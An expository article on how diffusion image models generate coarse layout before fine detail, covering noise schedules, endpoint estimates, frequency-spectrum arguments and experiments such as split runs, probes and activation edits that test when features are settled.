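# Coarse-to-fine generation in diffusion models: what is decided at which denoising step

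## How a diffusion model generates an image, and how coarse and fine are measured

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many small steps. The review *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) traces today's leading image, audio and video generators to this method. Early observers of these models noticed that large shapes tend to appear while the image is still mostly noise, and texture appears near the end. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats this coarse-to-fine refinement as a distinctive property of the method and links it to a practical advantage, which is that a user can steer the image while it is still forming.

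Researchers mostly agree that diffusion models generate coarse features before fine ones. They disagree about where this pattern comes from and how strict it is. Those disagreements depend on what happens inside a single denoising step and on what people measure when they call a feature coarse or fine.

### Adding noise and taking it away

The forward process is a fixed rule that turns an image into noise by degrees. The reverse process, which the network learns, turns noise into an image step by step. A timestep t marks a position on the path between the two: t = 0 is the finished image and t = 1 is pure noise, so generation runs from 1 down to 0 and "early" means noisy. (Papers on flow matching, a popular recent variant, usually count the other way. A t of 0.2 in one of them is a t of 0.8 here.)

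One line describes the forward process:

$$x_t = \alpha(t)\,x_0 + \sigma(t)\,\varepsilon$$

Here x_0 is the clean image, written as a list of pixel values, and ε is an equally long list of random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. α(t) sets how much of the image remains and falls from 1 to 0. σ(t) sets how much noise there is and, in most versions, rises from 0 to 1. Adding Gaussian noise many times has the same effect as adding it once at greater strength, so the formula gives the noisy image at any timestep without computing the earlier steps. Many models use α² + σ² = 1, which keeps the overall variance roughly constant. Flow matching uses α = 1 − t and σ = t, which gives a linear blend of image and noise.

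The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the image divided by the power of the noise. For images scaled to a variance of 1, it equals α(t)²/σ(t)². Researchers often use its logarithm, the log-SNR, because the ratio spans many orders of magnitude.

In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, which set the pattern for most later work, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) train a network to predict the noise in a noisy image. They take a training image, pick a timestep at random, mix in noise, and give the network the mixture and the timestep. The loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the noise that was mixed in. Other models predict the clean image instead, or a "velocity", which in flow matching is the noise minus the image. Since the mixture and its proportions are known, simple arithmetic converts any of these outputs into the others.

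To generate, a sampler starts from pure noise and calls the network repeatedly. Each call in effect splits the current state into an estimated image, x̂_0, and an estimated noise, ε̂. The simplest deterministic sampler then remixes the two in the proportions that belong to the next, slightly cleaner timestep s:

$$x_s = \alpha(s)\,\hat{x}_0 + \sigma(s)\,\hat{\varepsilon}$$

The sampler then calls the network again on the result. The sampler of Ho and colleagues also adds a little fresh noise after every step except the last. Dieleman (2023) explains in *Perspectives on diffusion* that a deterministic sampler and a random one can have the same distribution of noisy images at every noise level, although individual runs differ.

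In a deterministic run, the starting noise determines the whole picture, so the layout is always literally "decided" at the start. It is more useful to ask how much of the finished picture can be predicted from the noisy state at a given step, or what would change if fresh randomness were added at that step.

### Why the endpoint estimate starts out blurred

The estimated image x̂_0 is the endpoint estimate: the model's best estimate, at an intermediate step, of the finished image. For a network that predicts noise, it comes from rearranging the forward formula:

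$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma(t)\,\hat{\varepsilon}}{\alpha(t)}$$

The network can estimate the clean image from the very first step, but the other steps are still needed because that estimate is an average. Many different clean images could have led to the same noisy input, and the network minimizes its expected squared error by outputting their mean. Suppose a noisy input fits two pictures equally well, a face turned left and the same face turned right, and let D be the squared distance between them. If the network outputs the left-facing picture, its error is 0 half the time and D the other half, for an average of D/2. If it outputs the halfway blend, its error is always D/4. The blend has the lower average error, even though it looks like a double exposure.

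With thousands of candidates instead of two, the double exposure turns into a blur. Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, write the average out for a model that fits a finite training set perfectly. The endpoint estimate is then a weighted sum of the training images y_i, with weights

$$w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{SNR}(t)\,\left\| y_i - x_t/\alpha(t) \right\|^2\right)$$

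When the SNR is close to zero, all the weights are nearly equal and the estimate is the mean of the whole training set, which for a model trained on portraits is a generic face. As the SNR rises, the weight concentrates on the images nearest to the rescaled noisy state, and by the end it is all on one image. Real networks do not follow the formula that far. If they did, they would only reproduce their training images. On small-image models, Wang and Vastola found that actual runs depart from the formula most in late generation, so it is a good guide only to the early, blurry estimates.

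The same averaging holds for newer variants. *Multi-Resolution Flow Matching* (2026) uses it for the clean estimate implied by a flow-matching network's velocity. With a text prompt, the average is over images that fit both the prompt and the noisy state, so there are fewer possible images from the start. *Exact Posterior Score Estimation for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), a paper on restoring damaged images, describes the whole path as beginning at the average of all the possible answers and ending at one of them.

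*Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026) points out that the mean does not fully describe the range of clean images that fit a noisy input. A soft edge in the endpoint estimate may mean that the candidate images have soft edges there, but it may equally mean that they all have crisp edges a few pixels apart. Blur is therefore a sign that the candidates disagree, but it gives little indication of what they disagree about.

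### Three ways of watching the same run

What seems to come first depends on the quantity observed. Wang and Vastola compared three quantities in Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, with the prompt "a portrait of an aristocrat".

Most people look at the noisy state x_t, since that is what the sampler works on. In x_t, the whole portrait seems to have been there all along, hidden by noise that gradually clears, with no obvious outline stage.

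Wang and Vastola then looked at the difference between states at nearby steps, which they liken to the latest layer of paint on a canvas. Early differences often resemble a sketch of the final outline, while later ones look more and more like noise.

The endpoint estimate gives a third view of the process, in which a rough outline is visible at the first step. A generic face-like shape appears next, then blobs where the hair or hat and the body will be. Coarse facial features and colours follow, then facial hair, and the blob above the face becomes a hat. Fine detail in the face and clothes appears last. Ho and colleagues had already reported the same order, large features first and details last, in the endpoint estimates of a model trained on small photographs.

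All of this describes the same run, and the formulas above account for most of the disagreement. Wang and Vastola found that the noisy state stays very close to a weighted mix of the starting noise and the finished image. That mix accounts for 97.5 per cent of the variance along the path in Stable Diffusion and 98.9 per cent in a model of celebrity faces. The process therefore looks like a cross-fade, and any order among the features must be in the small remainder.

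The differences have their own quirk. For the deterministic sampler,

$$x_s - x_t = [\alpha(s)-\alpha(t)]\,\hat{x}_0 + [\sigma(s)-\sigma(t)]\,\hat{\varepsilon}$$

If α² + σ² = 1, the pair (α, σ) moves along a quarter circle. Near the start of generation, α changes quickly and σ barely changes, so the difference between consecutive steps is mostly the endpoint estimate. Near the end, σ changes quickly and α barely changes, so the difference is mostly noise being removed. In flow matching, α and σ change by equal amounts throughout, so the impression of "sketch first, noise later" partly reflects the choice of formula for α and σ.

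The endpoint estimate is therefore the most informative of the three, and Wang and Vastola call it the more principled choice. But it can mislead at the first step, when the outline it shows is close to the average of everything the model might produce. A face in the middle of the frame at that point mostly reflects what portraits have in common, so it is little evidence that the layout of this particular portrait is already settled.

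### Coarse and fine as spatial frequencies

Much of the research replaces the loose terms "outline" and "detail" with spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness varies across an image. Heavily blurring a photograph of a face leaves the low frequencies, which show the oval of the head, two dark patches for the eyes, and the direction of the light. Subtracting the blurred version from the original leaves the high frequencies, which look like a faint line drawing of the eyelashes, the rim of the lips, single hairs and the grain of the skin. Adding the two pictures together gives back the original exactly.

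The Fourier transform splits an image in the same way, but into many bands instead of two. It rewrites the image, without losing any information, as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with a spacing, a direction, a strength and a position. Squaring the strengths gives the power at each spatial frequency, and these values together make up the image's power spectrum. Researchers usually average the spectrum over all directions to get a single curve from coarse to fine.

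*Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (2024), another essay by Dieleman, compares two such curves. In ordinary photographs, power drops steeply as frequency rises, while the Gaussian noise that diffusion models add is white, meaning it has equal power at every frequency. A noisy image therefore has a separate SNR for each frequency as well as one overall. If P(f) is the image's power at frequency f and the noise has power 1, the SNR at that frequency is α(t)²P(f)/σ(t)². At a single timestep, the SNR can be far above 1 for the shape of the head and far below 1 for the eyelashes.

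Frequency is a convenient measure of coarse and fine, but it does not quite match what people mean by layout and detail. The power spectrum measures how much variation an image has at each scale but not where that variation is, so pictures of quite different things can have the same spectrum. A sharp roofline is part of a street scene's layout, yet its sharpness comes from high frequencies. *Generative modelling in latent space* (Dieleman, 2025) gives a related example of a dog in a field. Viewers hardly notice if the blades of grass change places, but they immediately notice a change of similar size in the dog's eyes. Both features are small, and a frequency band does not distinguish texture, like the grass, from part of an object, like the eyes.

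### Latent space

Most current image generators run diffusion in a latent space, a compressed representation of images, rather than on pixels. A separate encoder network turns each training image into a small grid of numbers, the diffusion model learns to generate such grids, and a separate decoder network turns a finished grid into pixels. In one example from *Generative modelling in latent space*, a 256 × 256 colour image becomes a 32 × 32 grid with 8 numbers in each cell, which is 24 times fewer numbers. The grid keeps the spatial layout of the image. When plotted in colour, Stable Diffusion's latents look like noisy, low-resolution images with odd colours, and the animals in them are still mostly recognisable, which is why Dieleman thinks of latents as "advanced pixels".

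A 32 × 32 latent grid can carry waves of at most 16 cycles across the picture, while the 256 × 256 pixel image can carry up to 128. Anything finer than 16 cycles has to come from the several numbers in each cell or from the decoder, which has learned to fill in plausible texture. Because the decoder runs after the last denoising step, some of the finest detail in a finished image is not decided during denoising.

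### A step number is not a noise level

The noise schedule is the pair of functions α(t) and σ(t). *Noise Schedule Design for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes it as controlling the rates at which images turn into noise and back. Different models use different schedules, so the same timestep can mean very different amounts of noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and a "linear" schedule, in which the variance of the noise added at each step grows in a straight line. A later "cosine" schedule slows the process down, because the linear one gets noisy too quickly for large images. The formulas give these SNRs, leaving out a small offset in the cosine schedule:

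| Timestep | Linear schedule | Cosine schedule | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.25 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 9 |
| t = 0.5 | 0.085 | 1 | 1 |
| t = 0.75 | 0.0034 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

At the midpoint of the linear schedule, the noise has nearly twelve times the power of the image, whereas in the other two schedules they have equal power. The layout could therefore be visible by the midpoint in one model but not in another, even if it appears at the same SNR in both.

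Samplers rarely use every timestep; Wang and Vastola's runs used 51. Many samplers space their steps evenly in t, some space them evenly in log-SNR, and others concentrate them towards the low-noise end, so "step 10 of 50" means little on its own. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* that common schedules leave a trace of the image at the last timestep, which should be pure noise, and that some samplers don't start from that timestep.

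In *Noise schedules considered harmful* (2024), Dieleman argues for dropping the time variable and using noise levels or log-SNR directly. This makes comparisons between models much more reliable, provided the images are the same size. Neighbouring pixels in a large image are nearly alike, so averaging each block of four hardly changes the picture but cuts the noise power to a quarter. A 512 × 512 image at an SNR of 0.25 therefore shows about as much large-scale structure as a 256 × 256 version at an SNR of 1. Model builders often shift their schedules to compensate, which also changes the timesteps at which a given edit can still take effect.

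## The evidence that layout settles early and detail late

Researchers first documented the coarse-to-fine order in 2020, on small photographs and celebrity faces, and have since found versions of it in much larger models. Their experiments test different things. When a paper reports that the layout is present after a few steps, it may mean that a person can see it, a program can predict it, new randomness no longer changes it, or a user can no longer change it. These can happen at quite different steps.

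### What Ho and colleagues measured in 2020

Ho and colleagues saw large features appear before details in the endpoint estimates on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as horse, truck and ship. Each estimate is an average of the images still possible at that step, so this order means that those images come to share large features before they share details.

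Another experiment tested how much of the final picture a noisy state determines. Ho and colleagues ran a model of 256 × 256 celebrity faces to a chosen step, then finished the run several times from the same noisy state. Their sampler adds fresh noise at later steps, so the runs diverged. They split runs at t = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On their linear schedule, the last three correspond to SNRs of 0.0034, 0.085 and 1.1.

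Runs that split at t = 1 produced very different faces despite starting from the same noise. Runs that split later shared gender, hair colour, eyewear, colour saturation, pose and expression. When the shared state was nearly clean, the faces differed only in fine details. Ho and colleagues concluded that the state at t = 0.75 already encodes attributes like these, although it looks like noise to a person.

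At an SNR of 0.0034, the noise has about 300 times the power of the image, but averaging the picture over blocks of 32 × 32 pixels cuts the noise power by a factor of 1,024. This leaves an 8 × 8 thumbnail in which the image has up to three times the power of the noise, depending on how much contrast the averaging removes. The thumbnail can show the angle of a head and the colour of the hair, but hardly a pair of glasses.

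Ho and colleagues compared the faces by eye and gave no counts. Two unrelated celebrity portraits often match in gender or in having no glasses, so some of the agreement at t = 0.75 could be coincidence.

They also blended pairs of real faces by adding noise to both, mixing the two noisy states, and denoising the mixture. At t = 0.5, the blends varied smoothly in pose, skin tone, hairstyle, expression and background, but not in eyewear. More noise gave coarser and more varied blends, and at t = 1 the results were new faces unrelated to the originals.

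### Most of the bits go to detail

Ho and colleagues also quantified the order by treating the CIFAR-10 model as a compression scheme. Suppose a sender has a photograph and a receiver has only the diffusion model. The sender transmits progressively cleaner versions of the photograph, starting with the noisiest. The receiver's model already roughly predicts the next version, so each message needs only enough bits to correct that prediction. At any point, the receiver can compute an endpoint estimate from what has arrived.

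The rate is the number of bits sent so far. The distortion is the typical error of the receiver's estimate (the root mean squared error), on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Ho and colleagues give the rate per colour value. The table shows the rate for a whole CIFAR-10 image, which is 3,072 times as large because the image has 3,072 colour values.

| Timestep reached | Bits received per image | Typical error |
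|---|---|---|
| t = 0.9 | 0 | 67.6 |
| t = 0.7 | 2 | 54.2 |
| t = 0.5 | 22 | 38.0 |
| t = 0.3 | 88 | 24.4 |
| t = 0.1 | 368 | 12.0 |
| t = 0 | 5,455 | 0.95 |

By the midpoint, the receiver has 22 bits, 0.4 per cent of the total, and the squared error has fallen by two-thirds. The last tenth of the process uses 93 per cent of the bits and reduces the typical error from 12 brightness levels to about 1. Removing that last error would take roughly 6,000 more bits, over half the bits needed for an exact copy. Ho and colleagues call this remaining error imperceptible.

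Ho and colleagues suggested that their results might be "hints of conceptual compression", a phrase from earlier work by Gregor and colleagues for a code that stores the gist of an image first and its details later. The figures fit that description only in part. Squared error measures brightness and colour, so a big patch of sky counts for far more than a small face, even if viewers care more about the face. An error of 12 levels is also visible in many pictures, so some of the many bits used in the last tenth encode detail that people can see. The scheme is also a way of interpreting the model's training objective, and it relies on a coding procedure that Ho and colleagues describe as intractable for data as large as images.

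### How much noise an image survives

Two years later, in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried to match noise levels to kinds of features. They used LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images using a vision network's activations and is meant to track how different the images look to people.

One experiment made three noisy images from each pair of celebrity photographs: two from one photograph, with different noise, and one from the other. It measured the LPIPS perceptual distance between noisy images with the same source and between those with different sources, averaging each over 200 such sets. With little noise, images from the same source are close together and images from different sources are far apart. As noise increases, the two distances converge, and once they are equal, LPIPS no longer shows which images came from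 the same photograph. Most of the convergence happens between signal-to-noise ratios of 1 and 0.01.

This measurement involves no diffusion model, only noisy images. To check it against a trained model, Choi and colleagues ran what later papers call a forward-backward experiment: they added noise to a photograph, let the model denoise it, and looked at what survived. (Other researchers have since counted how often the class of the object changes in such experiments.) The comparison here was by eye, at five noise levels. Together, the two tests led them to propose three stages:

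| Stage | SNR | What the denoised image has in common with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | below 0.01 | Overall colour scheme and similar broad features |
| Content | 0.01 to 1 | The features that make it recognisable |
| Clean-up | above 1 | Nearly everything |

Choi and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis. Based on it, they gave the clean-up levels less weight in training, which improved image quality on all five datasets they tried. When they reduced that weight almost to zero, the generated images had visible noise, so the clean-up stage is necessary.

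The same SNR boundaries fall at different timesteps in different models. On the linear schedule, the coarse stage lasts from t = 1 to about 0.67 and the content stage from there to about 0.26. On an unshifted flow-matching schedule, the coarse stage is over by t = 0.91 and the content stage by t = 0.5. The SNR boundaries also depend on image size. By the averaging argument, a 32 × 32 image needs an SNR up to 64 times higher than a 256 × 256 image to show the same large shapes, so these boundaries do not apply to CIFAR-10.

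These findings also conflict somewhat with the 2020 results on faces, in which Ho and colleagues report that a state at an SNR of 0.0034 preserves gender, expression and eyewear. Choi and colleagues find little more than the colour scheme below 0.01. Both groups judged 256 × 256 images by eye. The LPIPS curves do not resolve the disagreement, because LPIPS uses a network built for ordinary photographs, which may stop detecting a face in heavy noise before a diffusion model does. It is safer to conclude that broad layout and colour survive at an SNR of 0.0034, and that establishing whether the finer attributes do would require counting how often they are preserved.

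### Four claims that papers run together

Suppose someone says that the hat in a portrait "is decided" at a certain timestep. That could be any of the following:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The hat is visible | A person can see it in the endpoint estimate |
| The hat is predictable | A program can guess it from the noisy state, or from the network's activations, better than chance |
| The hat is fixed | Nearly every restart from that state, with fresh randomness, ends with a hat |
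| The hat is changeable | A deliberate intervention at that step can still remove or move it |

The sequence of endpoint estimates from Ho and colleagues, and those that Wang and Vastola decoded from Stable Diffusion, support the claim that layout becomes visible before detail. Recent models show the same pattern. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training image generators with rewards, tracks how well the endpoint estimate matches the prompt. The match improves steeply and then levels off, with the bend at 11 per cent of the way through denoising in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14 per cent in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21 per cent in FLUX.2-dev. At the bend, the decoded estimates already show the main layout. This finding about layout comes from inspecting the images, since the score measures only how well they match the text.

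Mazes provide a clearer test because a route either matches the final one or doesn't. In *Video Models Reason Early* (2026), video generators solve mazes by showing an object moving through them. For the vast majority of random seeds, the endpoint estimates converge on a rough route within the first few steps, and the later steps mostly improve how the video looks. *Just Image Transformers with Late-Stage Pixel Refinement* (2026) uses this order to save computation by running its compute-heavy module for fine detail only in the later, high-SNR steps, when that detail starts to emerge in the estimates.

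The final layout can be predicted early from the network's activations, which can carry information that isn't visible in its output. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of Stable Diffusion during 15-step runs. One probe predicted which pixels of the finished image would belong to the main object. Its Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with the actual object from 0 to 1, was 0.84 at step 5 and 0.85 at step 15. On a network with random weights, the score was at most 0.30.

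At step 2, a probe could already outline the object, although a person could not yet make it out in the decoded noisy state. A standard object-detection program also failed to find it in the same pictures. But Chen and colleagues decoded the noisy state rather than the endpoint estimate, so their comparison shows only that the probe does better than a viewer looking at the harder of the two pictures. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports stable layout cues in the activations of Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5 from about t = 0.8 to 0.7. Its evidence on this point is a set of colour-coded activation maps, which is weaker than a probe's score on unseen images.

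Ho and colleagues' split runs were an early test of the claim that layout settles early and detail late, and Choi and colleagues ran a similar test with denoised photographs. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) used a classifier instead of judging images by eye. They restarted the generation of a CIFAR-10 horse from many points along its path and used the classifier to count how many of the results were horses. The share rose rapidly between t = 0.65 and t = 0.5, and they treat the horse as decided at about t = 0.5. They saw similarly short intervals for features in Stable Diffusion 2.

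The study's main aim was to find which training images push a run towards its result and which push it away. Once it was settled that a run would produce a horse, the images found to push against the result began to be ones that looked like horses too, presumably because the run could by then end only in one horse or another.

In *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, Khilar (2026) paused 320 CIFAR-10 generation runs at 12 noise levels each and restarted every paused image 12 times, for 46,080 restarts in all. A question counts as decided at a given noise level if, at that level and every lower one, at least 11 of the 12 restarts agree with the original run's outcome. By this standard, whether the image shows a vehicle or an animal is decided at roughly twice the noise level at which the kind of animal is decided. The ratio varies from 1.75 to 2.5 depending on how strict the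 rule is. Noise level here measures amplitude, not power, so a factor of two is a fourfold difference in SNR. The result extends the coarse-to-fine order to categories, which have no obvious size in pixels.

Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap*, ran a similar test without restarting from a single state. They linked two runs of the image model DiT-XL/2 for a number of initial steps, let them finish separately, and compared the two final images at different scales. Low-frequency structure matched well before high-frequency detail did, at every link strength they tried. In the network's middle layers, however, local features briefly stabilised before global ones.

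Chen and colleagues also tried to move the main object. They edited the activations until the probe's outline of the object had shifted by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction, then let the run continue. When they made these edits in the first five of the 15 steps, the object in the new image overlapped the intended position with a median Dice score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for an object left in its original position. Continuing the edits beyond step 5 made almost no difference, and Chen and colleagues report that edits confined to later steps do not move the object effectively.

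### How the four claims relate

Predictability and fixity are closely linked, but predictability can begin much earlier. Khilar points out that, for a perfect model with a random sampler, the share of restarts that end in a class equals the probability of that class given the noisy image. If 60 per cent of restarts give a horse, a program that guesses "horse" is right 60 per cent of the time, far better than chance among ten classes, but the horse is not fixed because the other 40 per cent of restarts give something else. With a deterministic sampler, the gap between predictability and fixity can span the whole run, because a good enough program could in principle predict the whole picture from the starting noise.

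A feature can also be fixed without being visible in the endpoint estimate. Georgiev and colleagues note that this estimate approximates the average of the images that restarts would produce. If every restart produced a zebra but with the stripes in different places, stripes would be certain to appear in the final image but would average out to grey in the estimate. Conversely, the generic face in a portrait's first estimate is visible but not fixed.

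An intervention can still change a property that stays the same across restarts from a given step. Restarts only sample what the model would generate without intervention, while an intervention can produce outputs that the model would almost never generate otherwise. Whether a property can be changed therefore depends on the method and how strongly it is applied.

### A worked example: where the men will stand

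In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) tested several of these claims separately in one experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They gave the model the prompt "Several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background" and examined its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable objects. They then predicted where the men would be in the finished picture from where the "man" features were active.

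Consider the first step, at t = 1:

- **Visible?** No. The endpoint estimate contains no visual clue to the final scene.
- **Predictable?** Roughly. Over 5,000 test prompts, the predicted regions had an average overlap of about 0.26 with the real ones, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. Some of this may come from the prompt and not from the noise, since palm trees "in the background" tend to be in the upper part of a picture.
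- **Fixed?** Probably not. Tinaz and colleagues ran no restarts, but the faces of Ho and colleagues differed greatly when runs split at t = 1. The prompt makes it likely that men will appear, and leaves open where they stand.
- **Changeable?** Yes. In a separate test with ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog, Tinaz and colleagues edited the features to force an object into a chosen quarter of the picture. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance.

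At t = 0.5, the predicted regions are almost as accurate as they will ever be, and the same kind of edit succeeds only 35 per cent of the time. At the last step, it succeeds 23 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The paper therefore supports both the claim that layout emerges at the very first step, which is about prediction, and the claim that layout can still be changed then but is settled by the middle, which is about intervention.

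The 35 per cent figure may partly reflect weaker edits, because Tinaz and colleagues set the edit strength separately for each stage, at 4,000 for the early edits and 400 for the middle ones. They also say that further tuning would probably raise the success rates. In one failed edit at t = 0.5, they tried to move a large book to the top-left corner. The book stayed where it was, but a tea cup in that corner turned into a second book. The first book's position had settled by then, while the identity of the object in the corner could still change.

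## The view that noise imposes an order of spatial frequencies

The simplest explanation for the coarse-to-fine order rests on the frequency spectra of images and noise, not on neural networks. Photographs have less power at higher spatial frequencies, while white noise has equal power at all frequencies, so increasing noise hides fine detail first and large shapes last. A model that learns to reverse this process should therefore restore the large shapes first.

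As far as Dieleman knows, Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin (2022) were the first to make this argument about diffusion models, in *Generative Modelling with Inverse Heat Dissipation*. He extended it and gave it its best-known name in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*.

### How steeply the power falls

The power spectrum of natural images roughly follows a power law:

$$P(f) \approx \frac{K}{f^{a}}$$

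Here f is the number of cycles across the picture, K depends on the image's contrast and size, and the exponent a is usually close to 2. With an exponent of 2, doubling the frequency divides the power by 4. Dieleman averaged the spectra of photographs from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and fitted an exponent of 2.454, which means each doubling divides the power by about 5.5. He thinks the exponent is higher than usual because many of the photographs show man-made objects, whose smooth surfaces and straight edges have relatively little high-frequency content.

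These figures are for the power of a single wave pattern, and an image has many more fine patterns than coarse ones. With an exponent of 2, the larger number of fine patterns offsets their lower individual power, so the band from 64 to 128 cycles has as much total power as the band from 8 to 16. But the finer band's power is split among 64 times as many patterns, and white noise adds the same amount of power to each pattern.

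Rissanen and colleagues show that the power of the noise simply adds to the power of the image. If a wave has strength X in the image and a random strength N in the noise, its average power in the noisy image is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X+N)^2\big] = X^2 + 2X\,\mathbb{E}[N] + \mathbb{E}[N^2] = X^2 + \sigma^2$$

The middle term is zero because the noise is positive as often as it is negative. The spectrum of a noisy image is therefore the sum of the image's spectrum, which falls with frequency, and the noise's spectrum, which is flat. It follows the image at low frequencies and the noise at high frequencies, with a bend where the two are equal. As the noise gets stronger, the flat part rises and the bend moves towards lower frequencies, which Dieleman compares to a rising tide. On average, adding noise to a photograph is roughly equivalent to blurring it, except that noise replaces the lost detail.

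### The highest detectable frequency

To find out which frequencies are detectable at a given timestep, choose a threshold τ and call a wave detectable if its signal-to-noise ratio is above τ. From the formula for the SNR at a single frequency, this means

$$P(f) > \tau\,\frac{\sigma(t)^2}{\alpha(t)^2}$$

Because power falls with frequency, every wave up to some maximum frequency passes and every wave beyond it fails. Substituting the power law gives that maximum:

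$$f_{\max}(t) = \left(\frac{K}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\alpha(t)^2}{\sigma(t)^2}\right)^{1/a}$$

Dieleman sets τ to 1 and uses the linear path of flow matching, where α = 1 − t and σ = t. Suppose an image has power 10,000/f², a figure that makes the arithmetic easy. Then f_max = 100(1 − t)/t:

| Timestep | Highest detectable frequency (cycles across the picture) |
|---|---|
| t = 0.99 | 1 |
| t = 0.9 | 11 |
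| t = 0.75 | 33 |
| t = 0.5 | 100 |

At t = 0.99, only the broadest variation is detectable, such as a bright sky above dark ground. At t = 0.9, a 256 × 256 image has detectable features down to about 12 pixels wide. The finest horizontal and vertical waves in such an image, which have 128 cycles, become detectable at t = 0.44. By then all horizontal and vertical waves are detectable, and the remaining steps make them cleaner.

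For a real 256 × 256 image with a variance of 1 and an exponent of 2, K is nearer 2,000, so the highest detectable frequency is about 44 times the square root of the overall SNR. The three stages that Choi and colleagues proposed provide a rough check. Their boundaries, at SNRs of 0.01 and 1, correspond to about 4 and 44 cycles, or features about 30 and 3 pixels wide. In a portrait of that size, an eye is roughly 30 pixels wide. These sizes fit their observation that little more than the colour scheme survives below the first boundary and nearly everything survives above the second. Images with less contrast have a smaller K, which lowers both frequencies.

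### Generation as prediction of the next frequency band

In the example above, the waves between 11 and 33 cycles become detectable as t falls from 0.9 to 0.75. The waves below 11 cycles are already detectable by then, and the network can use them to predict the finer ones. The outline of a head, for instance, limits where the edges of the eyes can be.

Dieleman calls this approximate spectral autoregression. An autoregressive model predicts each element of a sequence from the ones before it, as most language models do with text. In a diffusion model, the sequence would be the frequency bands of an image, from coarse to fine. Some researchers have built image models that follow this sequence literally.

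*Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) applies this idea by starting a run at low resolution and increasing the resolution along the way, because noise dominates the high frequencies in the early steps.

### The best linear denoiser

A threshold treats each wave as either visible or hidden. In *Diffusion Probabilistic Model Made Slim*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) replace the threshold with a smooth curve, which they derive from the best possible denoiser that can only multiply each wave by a fixed number.

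Let c be that number for one wave, after rescaling the noisy image so that its signal has full strength. The expected squared error is

$$(1-c)^2\,P(f) + c^2\,\frac{\sigma(t)^2}{\alpha(t)^2}$$

The first term is the part of the image that the denoiser throws away, and the second is the noise that it lets through. If s is the SNR at that frequency, the error is smallest when

$$c = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

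This is the Wiener filter, a standard tool of signal processing. It keeps 99 per cent of a wave whose SNR is 100, half of a wave whose SNR is 1, and 1 per cent of a wave whose SNR is 0.01. Dieleman's threshold of 1 is therefore the point at which the filter keeps exactly half. As generation proceeds and the noise falls, the filter lets through higher and higher frequencies. (The formula in the paper, which is for a filter that predicts the noise, lacks a factor of σ(t), but the filter still widens in this way once the factor is restored.)

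The filter's cut-off is gradual. The share the filter keeps falls from 90 to 10 per cent as the SNR falls from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81 in power, or 9 in frequency if the exponent is 2. At t = 0.9 in the example, the filter keeps 90 per cent of a wave with about 4 cycles and 10 per cent of a wave with 33. This transition covers more than three of the seven doublings of frequency in a 256 × 256 image, which run from 1 cycle to 128.

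Yang and colleagues argue that the widening filter is a problem for small networks, which must behave differently at every step with few parameters. They shrank a model of face photographs from 274 million parameters to 22 million and compared the average spectra of generated and real faces. The error rose from 0.11 to 0.28 at low frequencies and from 0.75 to 3.35 at high frequencies. The small model has more trouble with detail, but the changing filter may not be the reason. Yang and colleagues also suggest that images rich in high frequencies are rare in the training data, so a small model learns them poorly.

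Yang and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a linear filter is a strong restriction. Such a filter handles each wave separately, so it cannot use a visible eye to infer where the eyelashes are. A real network can use this kind of context, so it may predict some high-frequency detail earlier than the linear filter would.

### What the proofs cover

Ning, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DCTdiff*, present what they call a theoretical proof that image diffusion is spectral autoregression. Their theorem gives the average power of a noisy image at frequency f:

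$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\hat{x}_t(f)|^2\big] = |\hat{x}_0(f)|^2 + \int_0^t g(s)^2\,ds$$

The hats mark Fourier transforms, and g(s) sets how fast the forward process adds noise at time s. This is the same sum that Rissanen and colleagues derived, written for noise that accumulates continuously. The proof assumes that the forward process does not shrink the image as it adds noise. This assumption does not limit the result, because rescaling a noisy image leaves its SNR unchanged.

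Ning and colleagues use the theorem to calculate when a wave's SNR falls to a given value. If the process adds noise at a constant rate and the exponent is 2, a wave with twice the frequency reaches that value in a quarter of the time.

The theorem covers only the forward process, so it does not prove that a model generates high frequencies last. There is still good reason to expect this order. At each timestep, a perfect sampler produces the same distribution of noisy images as the forward process, so the average power at each frequency must also match. It remains an open question how much a network can infer about a hidden wave from the visible ones.

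DCTdiff runs diffusion on the strengths of cosine waves, similar to those in a JPEG file, instead of on pixels. White noise is still white in this form, and the spectra of 50,000 face photographs show the same pattern of loss. The order is therefore not an artefact of working with pixels.

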